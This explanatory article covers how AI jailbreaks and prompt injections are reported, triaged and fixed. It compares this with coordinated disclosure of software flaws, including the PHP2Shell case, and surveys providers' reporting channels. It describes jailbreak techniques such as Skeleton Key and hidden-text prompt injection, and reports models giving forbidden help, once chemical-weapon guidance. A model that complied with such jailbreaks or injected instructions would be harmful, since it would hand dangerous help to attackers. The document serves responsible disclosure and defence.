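# Reporting and fixing AI jailbreaks, and prosecuting people who use them for crime

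## What a jailbreak is, and how software security handles reported flaws

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to do what its safeguards should block. Safeguards are the measures that a provider, the company that runs the model, uses to keep users from getting answers it considers dangerous. Providers usually train the model to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a bomb, and then add safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they judge dangerous. A jailbreak gets a prompt past these safeguards without removing them. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the user typically wraps a forbidden request in extra text, and the model answers it even though it refuses the same request without that text.

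The phrase "edge-case exploit" describes a jailbreak in engineers' terms. An edge case is an input so unusual that the designers did not plan for it, and an exploit is a working method of taking advantage of a flaw. The phrase fits because a provider cannot list every dangerous request in advance, so it trains the model on examples of what to refuse and relies on it to treat similar requests alike. A jailbreak is an input that falls outside what those examples covered. The word "edge" can mislead, though, because it suggests something rare and unimportant, while some jailbreaks give access to nearly everything the safeguards should have blocked.

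### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary security flaws

Suppose a public library sets up its chatbot to refuse to give away the endings of novels, write pupils' homework, or swear. A reader discovers a paragraph that, when placed before any of these requests, makes the chatbot comply. The paragraph is a universal jailbreak because it works across many harmful requests, though these are harmful only by the library's standards. A real example is "Do Anything Now", a prompt from the time of ChatGPT's launch that, according to CNAS, users could attach to almost any restricted question.

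Another reader finds an odd way of asking that makes the chatbot reveal the ending of one detective novel, but nothing else. This is a narrow jailbreak, which unblocks only one or a few specific behaviours.

An attacker can carry out a prompt injection without talking to the model. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read for someone else, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Microsoft's *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks* gives the example of a website with hidden text that moves one résumé to the top of the list when an employer screens applicants with AI. The employer has done nothing unusual and may never notice.

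An ordinary security flaw, by contrast, might let a reader see what her neighbour has borrowed by changing a digit in the address of the library's account page. This flaw involves no prompt, and retraining the chatbot would not fix it. Microsoft's Mark Russinovich made this distinction in 2024 when he described a jailbreak named Skeleton Key. In a passage that appears in Security Boulevard's *Skeleton Key the Latest Jailbreak Threat to AI Models* (2024), he wrote that it was an attack on the model itself and did not give access to another user's data or control of the system.

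This distinction determines where a flaw can be reported. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they run for security flaws. Such programmes exist for flaws that expose company data or other people's accounts. Both writers have reported jailbreaks themselves, Rich Barton-Cooper as an individual researcher and Adam Gleave as head of FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers, and they argue for the interests of people who find jailbreaks.

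### The three-part response

One response to a jailbreak has three steps, each taken by a different party. The finder (whoever discovers the flaw, whatever they then do with it) tells the provider. The provider's engineers then change the model, the classifiers or the rules about who gets access. Such a change is a mitigation, because it can make the exploit harder to reproduce without removing its cause. The police and the public prosecutor handle the prosecution of anyone who used the exploit to commit a crime. They may start from a victim's complaint or from a referral, which is a provider's decision to pass a user's details or activity to the police.

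This sequence is not an agreed industry standard, and it often fails at the first step. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave could name only OpenAI and Anthropic, among the leading developers, as offering any concrete route for reporting a jailbreak. The steps can also happen out of order, since a provider may first learn of a jailbreak by seeing someone use it to commit a crime. When a good-faith researcher, a finder who tests a system to get its flaws fixed, reports a jailbreak that nobody has misused, there is nothing to prosecute. The researcher could still face legal action, and some companies address this with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over research that follows stated rules.

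### How software security does it

Software security has a decades-old procedure for reporting and fixing flaws, called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call this a "hard-won compromise following extensive tug-of-war between researchers and vendors". Vendors feared that early publication would help attackers, while researchers feared that companies would delay fixing flaws without the threat of publication. Keeping the report private for a limited time partly addresses both concerns.

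In full, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The finder reports the flaw privately, to a security address or through a closed form, and keeps it off public bug trackers. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a report typically includes a summary of the impact, the affected versions and, where possible, steps that reproduce the flaw. That is a fair template for anyone.
2. The maintainer, meaning the company or volunteer team responsible for the software, acknowledges the report. This sounds like a courtesy, but a finder who hears nothing cannot tell a slow team from an absent one.
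3. The maintainer reproduces the flaw. In the team that looks after PHP, a programming language behind most of the world's websites, no report gets a verdict until a person has read it and tried to reproduce it, as team member Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, explains. AI tools have made this step heavier. Between July and October 2026 the team published 15 flaws, and it also had to check over 100 other reports that were mistaken, repeated a known flaw or could not be reproduced, by the count in the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).
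4. The maintainer writes a fix and tests it, sometimes with the finder's help.
5. Meanwhile an embargo holds: everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it from the public for an agreed period. Companies that must pass the fix on to their own customers may get it early, under the same promise of silence.
6. The maintainer releases the fix together with a public advisory that tells users which versions have the flaw, how bad it is and what to do.
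7. The advisory credits the finders by name or by account name.

Some flaws affect many companies' products at once, and some companies do not respond to reports. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled such cases since 1988. Its staff receive reports, coordinate fixes among the affected vendors, help arrange the embargo, and make sure an advisory is published once the fixes are out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that having a coordinator prevents any single vendor from suppressing a finding indefinitely.

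Almost every serious flaw gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier and a CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score. The identifier consists of a year and a serial number, such as CVE-2026-109618. It lets different organisations confirm that they mean the same flaw, but doesn't indicate severity, which the CVSS score measures. To calculate the score, an assessor answers a fixed set of questions about whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attack needs a login or a click by the victim, and how much the attacker could then read, alter or disable. A formula turns the answers into a number from 0 to 10, and scores of 9.0 or higher count as critical. CVE-2026-109618 is one of two flaws in PHP that became publicly known in October 2026. On the day of the fix, Daubois (2026) noted in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security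 team* that the flaw was rumoured to have a score of 10.0, while PHP's own notice put it at 9.2.

Many companies also run a bug bounty, a programme that pays finders for reports that meet its rules. Bounties can conflict with coordinated disclosure, though people tend to speak of the two as one thing. Coordinated disclosure ends in publication, but a company that pays a bounty can attach a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the finder to reveal stated information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who have documented that NDAs are spreading in software bounties and weakening the older norm of publication.

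### How long an embargo lasts

The older norm was an embargo of a few months. Current policies vary considerably. Two of the more telling ones come from the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, which now use their models to search other people's software for flaws and so are finders themselves.

Anthropic sets a 90-day disclosure deadline for flaws that it reports before the end of 2026. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens that for reports from 1 January 2027. The company aims to share details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, or as soon as a patch is out if that comes first. It presents the policy as a response to AI tools that find flaws "faster and cheaper". The likely reason for the shorter periods is that an attacker's model may find a flaw soon after one company's model can, so keeping the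 flaw secret protects users for less time than it used to.

OpenAI declines to commit to strict timelines. It normally publishes only with the maintainer's explicit consent, but lists the circumstances in which it may publish without it.

| | Anthropic (reports from 1 January 2027) | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Default timing | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for other flaws, or on release of a patch if sooner | No fixed date; usually waits for consent |
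| Maintainer is working on a fix but needs longer | May grant 14 more days on request | No deadline to extend |
| Attackers already exploit the flaw | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | May publish without consent |
| Maintainer does not respond | Aims to turn to an outside coordinator after 15 days and publish at the deadline | May publish, or inform bodies such as the US cybersecurity agency CISA |
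| Full technical details | Generally 30 days after the patch | No set interval |
| Check before sending | A human researcher generally confirms each finding | A security engineer reviews each report |

A maintainer can plan around Anthropic's dates, and users know they will hear of the flaw eventually. OpenAI's policy puts less pressure on a small team with a hard problem, but the outcome depends on whether OpenAI judges that the team has "acted with appropriate diligence". Both companies allow themselves exceptions to their own rules.

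Neither policy applies to jailbreaks of the companies' own models. OpenAI's covers only third-party software, and Anthropic handles reports from outside researchers under a separate policy. If Anthropic reports a critical flaw to a volunteer maintainer in 2027, the maintainer will have 30 days to fix it. Neither policy sets a similar deadline for the companies to fix a jailbreak that someone reports to them.

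### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The two PHP flaws, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell, were a hard test of the procedure. Under certain conditions, they let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in, and roughly 70% of websites use PHP.

Much of the delay came before any outsider had reported the flaw. According to the PHP Foundation, a developer noticed the first signs in 2024 while fixing a different problem that an outside audit had found. Nobody could then show a way to exploit the flaw, and every proposed fix would have broken older programs, opened servers to a different attack, or forced changes to many third-party extensions. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree. Work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation, which funds several of the developers involved, calls this "a structural failure".

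On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported a working attack with the same root cause, and the fix became the top priority. OpenAI and another security firm, Wiz, found the flaw independently. The Foundation dates OpenAI's first report to the same day as Calif's. Clint Gibler, who heads OpenAI's cyber research team, places it in the following weeks, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026). Either way, several teams found the same flaw within weeks of each other, which weakens the assumption that a flaw will stay secret for 90 days.

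According to Daubois's timeline, the maintainers opened their advisory on 27 August, proposed a fix on 25 September and finished it on 18 October. The fix came out 71 days after Calif's report. Under Anthropic's 2027 timetable, a 30-day deadline with a 14-day extension would have expired on 24 September, the day before the maintainers proposed their fix. Anthropic can adjust deadlines for exceptionally complex repairs and presumably would have done so here, but this case suggests it may have to do so often.

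The release was due on Thursday 22 October, and the embargo held until that Tuesday, when the two CVE numbers began to circulate online. An anonymous post on the forum Hacker News was taken down, but screenshots had already spread, and the security firm watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. Calif accidentally published a video of the exploit and deleted it too late. The maintainers brought the release forward to 14:00 UTC on Wednesday 21 October, but Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the fix in advance, published it at 07:41 that morning. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, did not dispute the timing when TechTarget reported it, though he objected to the Foundation's criticism.

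Six hours matter because attackers can use a fix to find the flaw. In July 2026, a patch came out for a serious flaw that the security firm Searchlight Cyber had found in the website software WordPress. The firm withheld the technical details to give site owners time to install the patch, but exploit code began to appear within hours as people compared the patched program with the old one. A policy of waiting 30 days after a patch before giving full details, like Anthropic's, therefore gives users less than 30 days to update before attackers can work out the flaw.

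Many organisations switched systems off after the fix was released but before they had installed it. Alion (2026), in *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取*, reported from Taiwan that security agencies in Britain, the EU and the United States had advised organisations that could not patch immediately to consider doing this. The Wikimedia Foundation shut down several systems as a precaution, and some readers temporarily lost access to parts of Wikipedia. The British authorities took more than 30 government services offline. Dutch, German, Belgian and French government sites also went offline.

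It is hard to say how much harm the broken embargo did. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that attack attempts had begun on 17 October, three days before the leak, so the embargo had not kept the flaw from everyone. Mass activity followed soon after the release. People were already asking why the predicted wave of attacks had been so slow to arrive the same week that Jones (2026) wrote, in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*, that CISA and outside researchers had confirmed successful attacks by 27 October. Three days later, Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security* that defenders had largely averted mass website hacks.

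That same day, attackers began combining one of the PHP flaws with a second weakness to break into network gateways made by Check Point. They first attacked Israeli organisations, using malware that wipes data, and from 2 November they attacked targets in other countries without the wiper. Jones (2026), in *PHP2Shell flaw exploited in chained attacks targeting unpatched Check Point gateways*, reported that the gateways had not been patched. In mid-November the PHP maintainers issued more critical fixes, one of which repaired an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

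On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether "Black October" had been a real emergency or an overreaction. The known damage seems to have come more from machines left unpatched for days after the release than from the one day lost to the leak. But nobody can count the attacks that the shutdowns prevented, so it is hard to tell whether the shutdowns were necessary.

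### Where jailbreaks differ

The PHP flaws were painful to repair, but both lay in identifiable parts of the program, its memory management and its error handling, and the team could go back and finish the first fix when it proved incomplete. A jailbreak has no single faulty line of code. Training gives a model an approximate boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer. Better examples sharpen the boundary, but CNAS explains that no model generalises perfectly from its examples, so some inputs will always fall on the wrong side. Microsoft (2024) reported that it had dealt with a jailbreak technique known as Crescendo in its safety filters, yet AI models remained susceptible and people kept discovering variations. A provider that announces it has fixed a jailbreak may therefore mean only that the reported version no longer works.

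People disagree about how discouraging this should be. Google has said that one reason it doesn't run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks is that such fixes require long-term effort. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods let a provider block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Providers also have a clear advantage over the PHP team because they run the model on their own servers, so a mitigation reaches every user at once and no site owner has to install anything. This advantage doesn't extend to open-weight models, because anyone can download their files and the maker cannot change copies already downloaded.

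A jailbreak also often works on several providers' models. Microsoft found that Skeleton Key affected several of the models it tested, from more than one company, and shared its findings with the other providers before publishing. PHP had one group of maintainers, who could choose a single release date and move it when the flaw leaked. When a jailbreak works on four companies' models, none of them can set the date for the others, and a finder who publishes after the first company's fix exposes the other three. In software, CERT/CC exists to handle this sort of problem.

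The harm a jailbreak can do depends on what the model is capable of. A flaw that lets a stranger run code on a web server is dangerous on nearly any server. A jailbreak, in Russinovich's words, narrows "the gap between what the model is capable of doing" and what it is willing to do. If the model is capable of little, even a complete jailbreak does little harm. The library's chatbot, for example, only gives away an ending. The same prompt can become dangerous later if the provider puts a more capable model behind it. CVSS doesn't measure this, and AI companies have begun to draw up separate severity scales for jailbreaks. To tell a provider how serious a jailbreak is, a finder has to name the model and version on which it worked.

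## How to report a jailbreak to the provider

Someone who finds a jailbreak has to send the provider's engineers enough information to reproduce it. The report should also contain as little dangerous material as possible, because it will pass through mailboxes and ticket systems that the finder cannot see into. Careful testing and redaction mostly meet both requirements. Choosing where to send the report is harder, because several large providers have no proper channel for reporting jailbreaks.

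### Testing and keeping records

A useful first step is to check whether the provider intends to block the behaviour at all. Anthropic lists what the safety classifiers on Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, should and should not stop. It does not try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts), and it publishes those instructions itself. Its cybersecurity classifiers also do not cover cheating at games or solving captchas. When OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Bug Bounty, it excluded jailbreaks that only get a model to use rude language or repeat information that is easy to find with a search engine.

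The finder should then stop testing as soon as they have proved that the jailbreak works. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks people who test the company's computer systems to exploit a flaw only as far as they must to prove that it exists, and to keep none of the data they come across. Anthropic wrote that rule for ordinary security flaws, but it suits jailbreaks well. One full answer to a request that the model should have refused is enough proof. More answers on the same topic add little and leave the finder holding more dangerous material.

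Measuring a success rate takes repeated tries, so the finder should measure it with the mildest request that the safeguard still blocks. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* admits people by application and gives participants a set of test questions and free access to the model for authorised testing. Anyone else is testing without that permission and may be breaking the provider's terms of use.

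The record should let a stranger repeat the test. The finder should write down, at the time:

- the model's name and exact version, and whether the test went through the public app or the API (the connection that programmers use to send requests to a model directly), since the safeguards may differ;
- the date, time and time zone, because a provider can adjust its classifiers without renaming the model, and a jailbreak that worked on Monday may fail on Thursday;
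- the settings, including temperature (which controls how much the answers vary from one try to the next), web search, memory and any custom instructions;
- how many tries succeeded, out of how many, and what counted as a success;
- what the model did with the same requests when the finder left the jailbreak out.

People forget to report how the model responds to the same request without the jailbreak wording. If the model still answers, the finder may have found a gap in the safeguards, but the wording didn't bypass them.

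The finder includes the full prompt, because engineers cannot reproduce the jailbreak without it, and sends it only through the provider's private channel. Engineers can produce the dangerous answer themselves, so the finder can black out quantities, materials and working code, leaving just enough to show that the model complied, such as the opening line and the number of steps. If the report gives the account name and the time of the test, the provider can usually look for the full conversation in its own records.

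A finder should not save or send sexual images of children, even in redacted form, because possessing them can be a crime whatever the purpose. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes a reporting tool whose first step directs anyone who has come across such material to the authorities. The tool does not accept the material itself.

### A specimen report

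Suppose the library's chatbot runs on a model called Quill, and a rival company sells one with the same rules that runs on a model called Inkpot. A reader has found the paragraph that makes Quill comply. She runs the same twenty requests on both models: ten for the endings of novels, five for homework and five for swearing. Her report to Quill's provider might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
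| Summary | A paragraph placed before a request makes Quill ignore its rules on endings, homework and swearing |
| Model and access | Quill 3.1, public web chat, free account |
| Date and time | 1 December 2026, 09:10 to 10:40 UTC |
| Settings | Defaults, web search off, a new conversation for each try |
| Method | Full paragraph in the attached encrypted file; I have not published it |
| What counts as success | The chatbot gives the true ending, completes the homework or swears on request |
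| Result on Quill | 18 of 20 (endings 10 of 10, homework 5 of 5, swearing 3 of 5) |
| Same requests without the paragraph | 0 of 20 |
| Result on another company's model | Inkpot 2.0: 5 of 20 (endings 5 of 10, homework 0 of 5, swearing 0 of 5) |
| Evidence | Three screenshots with the endings blacked out |
| Other reports | Separate report to Inkpot's provider on the same day |
| Plans to publish | A general account, on a date I would like to agree with you |
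| Reply requested | Confirmation by 4 December, with a reference number and a named contact |

Eighteen successes in 20 tries is 90%, but the sample is small. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result is consistent with a true success rate of about 68% to 99%. For 5 out of 20, the range is about 9% to 49%. The ranges do not overlap, so the paragraph almost certainly works better on Quill. An engineer can calculate these ranges from the counts but not from the percentages alone.

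The breakdown is more useful than the total. The paragraph unblocks all three kinds of request on Quill, which makes it a universal jailbreak. It looks narrow on Inkpot, but ten failures are too few to be sure. If the paragraph worked one time in five on homework and swearing, ten attempts in a row would still fail about one time in nine.

Inkpot's 25% is also more serious than it sounds. The paragraph gets an ending out of Inkpot on half the tries, so if each try is independent, a reader who asks three times has a seven in eight chance of getting one. Attackers can retry too. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts some prompt injections only if they work at least 50% of the time. If a provider applied the same threshold to jailbreaks, Inkpot's overall rate of 25% would fall short, though the 50% rate for endings would just meet it.

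### What AI companies accept

Many AI companies give the finder nowhere to send a report. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies whose products contain substantial AI. They took the names from product lists by the market-research firm Gartner, then searched for each company's policy on bounty platforms, on the web, and in the standard text file where a website can state how to report flaws. They found 168 documents and labelled every passage that dealt with AI. To check the labels, two of the researchers separately coded the same 100 passages and largely agreed. They also traced how the policies had changed up to August 2025.

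Of the 264 companies, 36% had no reporting channel, 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the rest gave only a contact address. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Companies are most willing to accept reports of AI flaws that look like ordinary security breaches. Three of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them, compared with ten of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection and all nine that mentioned unauthorised access to data.

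A percentage based on three out of eleven isn't very reliable, and companies may fix AI flaws that their policies don't mention. The policy for Cursor, a coding tool, didn't mention AI flaws, but the company had fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. The data also end before OpenAI launched its Safety Bug Bounty and before Anthropic opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks. Still, the study covers far more companies than the few usually discussed in this debate, and most of the others had made no plans for jailbreak reports.

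A finder may not know whose model is at fault, because a shop's chatbot often runs on a model that the shop does not control. Piao and colleagues recommend that such companies either forward reports to the model's provider or disclose which model they use. Until they do, a finder who can identify the underlying model should report to both companies. The provider is more likely than the shop to have considered AI flaws. Of the companies that make models, 48% mentioned AI flaws in their policies and only 8% had no reporting channel.

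Eight of the companies said they excluded AI flaws because these lacked demonstrable impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Meta objected that some AI problems "cannot consistently be reproduced". Counts like those in the specimen are a fair answer to that objection, because a jailbreak that works 18 times in 20 is consistent enough for an engineer to study.

Google makes a more developed case. It says that fixes require long-term effort, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute. It also says that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that fully preventing jailbreaks may not be feasible.

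The point about sessions makes sense for ordinary security, where the worry is that one user can reach another's data. It is much weaker for a jailbreak that yields weapon instructions, because the people at risk are outside the session. The difficulty of a fix is also not a good reason to reject a report. The PHP flaw was hard to repair too, and Calif's report still prompted work on a fix.

### Anthropic's four routes

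Anthropic has more ways to report a jailbreak than any other large provider, and it is easy to pick the wrong one.

The invited bounty pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets past the classifiers guarding against biological weapons. Participants must extract detailed answers to Anthropic's set of test questions, and the company uses its own grading rubric to set the payment on a sliding scale. Applications are open all year. Everyone who joins must sign an NDA.

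In January 2026, anyone could use the public form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page, without applying first, to submit a universal jailbreak that elicits information about biological threats. The page listed no reward and no date for a reply.

Anthropic takes reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through a programme on HackerOne, a platform that runs bug bounties for companies. It opened the programme after a reported jailbreak led to the model's shutdown. Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise most of the industry's arrangements but approve of this one. The programme pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA, and finders may tell other affected providers. A finder whose cyber jailbreak works only on a different Claude model should ask whether the programme covers it before submitting.

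Everything else goes by email. In the May 2026 rules for its ordinary security bounty, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks but asks finders to send them to the modelbugbounty mailbox. Its February 2025 disclosure policy gives a different mailbox, usersafety. It makes sense to write to modelbugbounty and copy in usersafety. In both documents, Anthropic asks for enough detail to replicate the problem.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that a finder outside the bounties "has nowhere to safely disclose a CBRN jailbreak directly to developers". CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If Anthropic's public form was still open by then, it is a counterexample, because a finder with a universal jailbreak on a biological topic could report the jailbreak there without joining the bounty.

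But the exception covers only one company and one of the four kinds of weapon, and it excludes narrow jailbreaks. Someone who finds a chemical weapons jailbreak would have to use Anthropic's email route, for which the company states no protection from legal action and promises no reply. If "safely" includes legal protection and a reply, Barton-Cooper and Gleave are mostly right. Their claim seems to hold as written for other providers.

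### OpenAI's campaigns and the November increase

OpenAI has long treated jailbreaks as a poor fit for bounties. When it launched its first bounty in 2023, it asked people to report model safety issues through a separate form, explaining that such issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*.

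OpenAI now pays for jailbreaks only in occasional private campaigns on particular kinds of harm. For its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), it invited people with experience in security, AI testing, or chemical and biological risk to find a single prompt that would get ChatGPT agent to answer all ten of the company's chemical and biological test questions. It has since run a similar campaign for GPT-5.5. Someone who finds a jailbreak between campaigns has to wait for the next one or report it another way.

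The other route is the Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI opened to the public in March 2026. It runs on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, SecurityWeek reported, and pays up to $7,500, according to the journalist Tom Quinn. The program is mainly for agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf, and it excludes jailbreaks. However, OpenAI considers flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and the company could fix them in a few definite steps. Anyone reporting such a flaw should propose the fix as well as describe the problem.

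In November 2026 OpenAI raised the rewards in its security bounty, which covers vulnerabilities in its software. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the middle of the reward range for medium, high and critical findings had more than quadrupled on average. Pogorelec mentions no change for jailbreaks, so the increase almost certainly does not cover them. The top security payout is now about 23 times the $7,500 maximum that Quinn reported for the Safety Bug Bounty in the spring, which gives skilled finders a financial reason to look for software vulnerabilities instead of jailbreaks.

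### Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Microsoft

Google directs people who want to report a jailbreak to the feedback tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that a user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement. A user can also file a legal complaint explaining why the answer was unlawful in their country, though Google warns that it may take no action. Neither tool has a place to describe the jailbreak method.

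Meta also excludes jailbreaks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave name no other way to report them to the company. Whether Microsoft accepts them is less clear. Piao and colleagues count Microsoft among nine "active supporters" of AI reports because it publishes a separate table for rating the severity of AI flaws and has often revised what it pays. But they put Google and Meta in the same group, so being in it does not mean that a company accepts jailbreaks, and they do not name the three companies that do. A finder should check Microsoft's current table for the exact type of flaw before sending a report.

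SpaceXAI also excludes model issues from its bounty, but it accepts reports of them through a safety mailbox. Barton-Cooper used that mailbox in October 2025, when the company was still called xAI, to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear, step-by-step guidance on building a massively destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

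This is one finder's account of one report. xAI may have fixed the flaw without writing back, but outsiders can't tell. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some providers may prefer not to acknowledge such reports, because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue them for negligence. Legal scholars raised that worry in 2024. No public evidence shows that this worry influenced xAI, and an overloaded or badly organised mailbox would explain the silence equally well.

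The table lists the routes that accept at least some jailbreaks, with the month of the latest rules or description for each.

| Route | Accepts | Open to | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, invited bounty (May 2026) | New universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Up to $35,000 |
| Anthropic, public form (January 2026) | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Anyone | None mentioned |
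| Anthropic, HackerOne programme (August 2026) | Cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Anyone | None |
| Anthropic, email (May 2026) | Any jailbreak | Anyone | None mentioned |
| OpenAI, private campaigns (March 2026) | Jailbreaks for the harm that the campaign names | Accepted applicants | Depends on the campaign |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Only flaws with a direct path to harm and a definite fix, case by case | The public | Up to $7,500 |
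| Google, feedback tools (August 2026) | Single bad answers, with no place for the method | Any user | None |
| SpaceXAI, safety mailbox (August 2026) | Model issues | Anyone | None mentioned |

### Getting an answer

The finder should use the first message to ask for an acknowledgement that includes a reference number, a contact person and a date for the next update. An automatic reply doesn't show that anyone has read the report. Anthropic promises to acknowledge ordinary security reports within three business days, but gives no such figure for jailbreaks reported by email or through the public form. Three business days is a reasonable request elsewhere too.

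If the company doesn't reply, the finder can write to its general security address and ask for the right team, without including the prompt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave often had to go through people they knew inside the companies, which most finders cannot do. The finder should not turn the reminder into a threat or a demand for money. Anthropic's research rules forbid both, and anyone who reads the message later may take it for extortion.

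### Reporting to several providers at once

A jailbreak that works on several companies' models calls for a separate report to each company, as Anthropic requests in its disclosure policy. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which coordinates the response to software flaws that affect many vendors, has handled jailbreaks at least once. Two finders each reported a jailbreak that worked on many chatbots with almost the same wording. CERT/CC then published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a notice numbered VU#667211. It lists eight affected services for one jailbreak and seven for the other, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot.

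CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published on 25 April, which gave the first five companies 50 days to respond and X 17. A finder could have given all seven companies the same notice in one afternoon, but would have had less standing to make them reply.

Even CERT/CC had limited success with that. Its notice includes a statement from only one company, DeepSeek, which called the finding a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in the system's architecture. CERT/CC recorded that it had received no statement from the other six, but elsewhere in the notice it wrote that various affected vendors had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. Perhaps some of them replied privately, but the notice doesn't show which chatbots were fixed.

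CERT/CC rated both jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, but thought the risk was higher because so many systems shared the weakness. It published general descriptions of both methods. A finder who reports a more dangerous jailbreak to CERT/CC should agree with it beforehand on what the public notice will contain.

On 1 July 2026, Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI, an open-source website meant to make reporting easier. A finder describes a flaw once and selects everyone who should know about it. They developed the site with 49 experts from 32 organisations, after comparing 12 existing reporting systems that differed in scope, in the information they collected and in their disclosure rules. The form has six required fields and up to 30 optional ones, and shows only the questions relevant to the case. It then suggests recipients, which may include model developers, CERT/CC and public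 databases of AI incidents.

At launch, FLARE-AI delivered reports only to "a few organizations" that had agreed to take them, and Zhu and colleagues did not name them or say how many there were. For most of the recipients it suggested, FLARE-AI only gave the finder a list of them and a file to download and send. This is still useful, because the finder writes the report once and has a list of places to try. But FLARE-AI cannot create a reporting channel at a company that does not want one, and a finder should check which reports were delivered.

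Finders can also sell a jailbreak to a broker, which earns its money from companies that want early warning of new attacks or tools to test for them. 0DIN, which began at Mozilla, works this way. Selling to a broker is attractive when the provider pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note Anthropic's warning that some people may sell jailbreaks on the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels.

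A legitimate broker is a much better buyer than a criminal, but its customers may hear of a jailbreak before the provider has blocked it. Before selling, the finder should ask when the broker will tell the provider and who else will see the prompt. Finders should also get written confirmation that they can still report the jailbreak directly to the provider if they sell it.

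## Judging how serious a jailbreak is

A provider's engineers have to establish what a reported jailbreak does and how much it would help an attacker before the provider can decide how quickly to act. Software teams call this triage. CNAS has proposed that the US government triage jailbreaks by reproducing the attack, trying variants, testing it on other models, assessing its severity, and matching the response to the result. The same procedure would suit a provider.

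### From report to urgency

The engineers run the finder's prompt on the same model version with the same settings, then run the same requests without the jailbreak wording. If the prompt fails, the finder may still be right, because the provider may have adjusted a classifier since the finder's test or the engineers may have stopped testing too soon.

Next they change one thing about the jailbreak at a time. The provider of Quill, the model behind the library's chatbot, might cut the reader's paragraph in half, spread it over several messages, or try it on requests the reader never made. From these variants, the engineers learn how broad the jailbreak is and whether a fix aimed at the reported wording would leave near copies working.

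The engineers also have to decide how bad the unblocked behaviour is. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, can do great harm but are also daily work for security professionals.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems, mostly help defenders.
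- Benign uses include debugging and installing patches.

Anthropic blocks many low-risk requests as a precaution, and it calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only those.

The next step is to compare the jailbroken model with other tools. After Amazon researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic checked whether weaker models could do the same work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration in the report. Anthropic named eight of these models, including five of its own.

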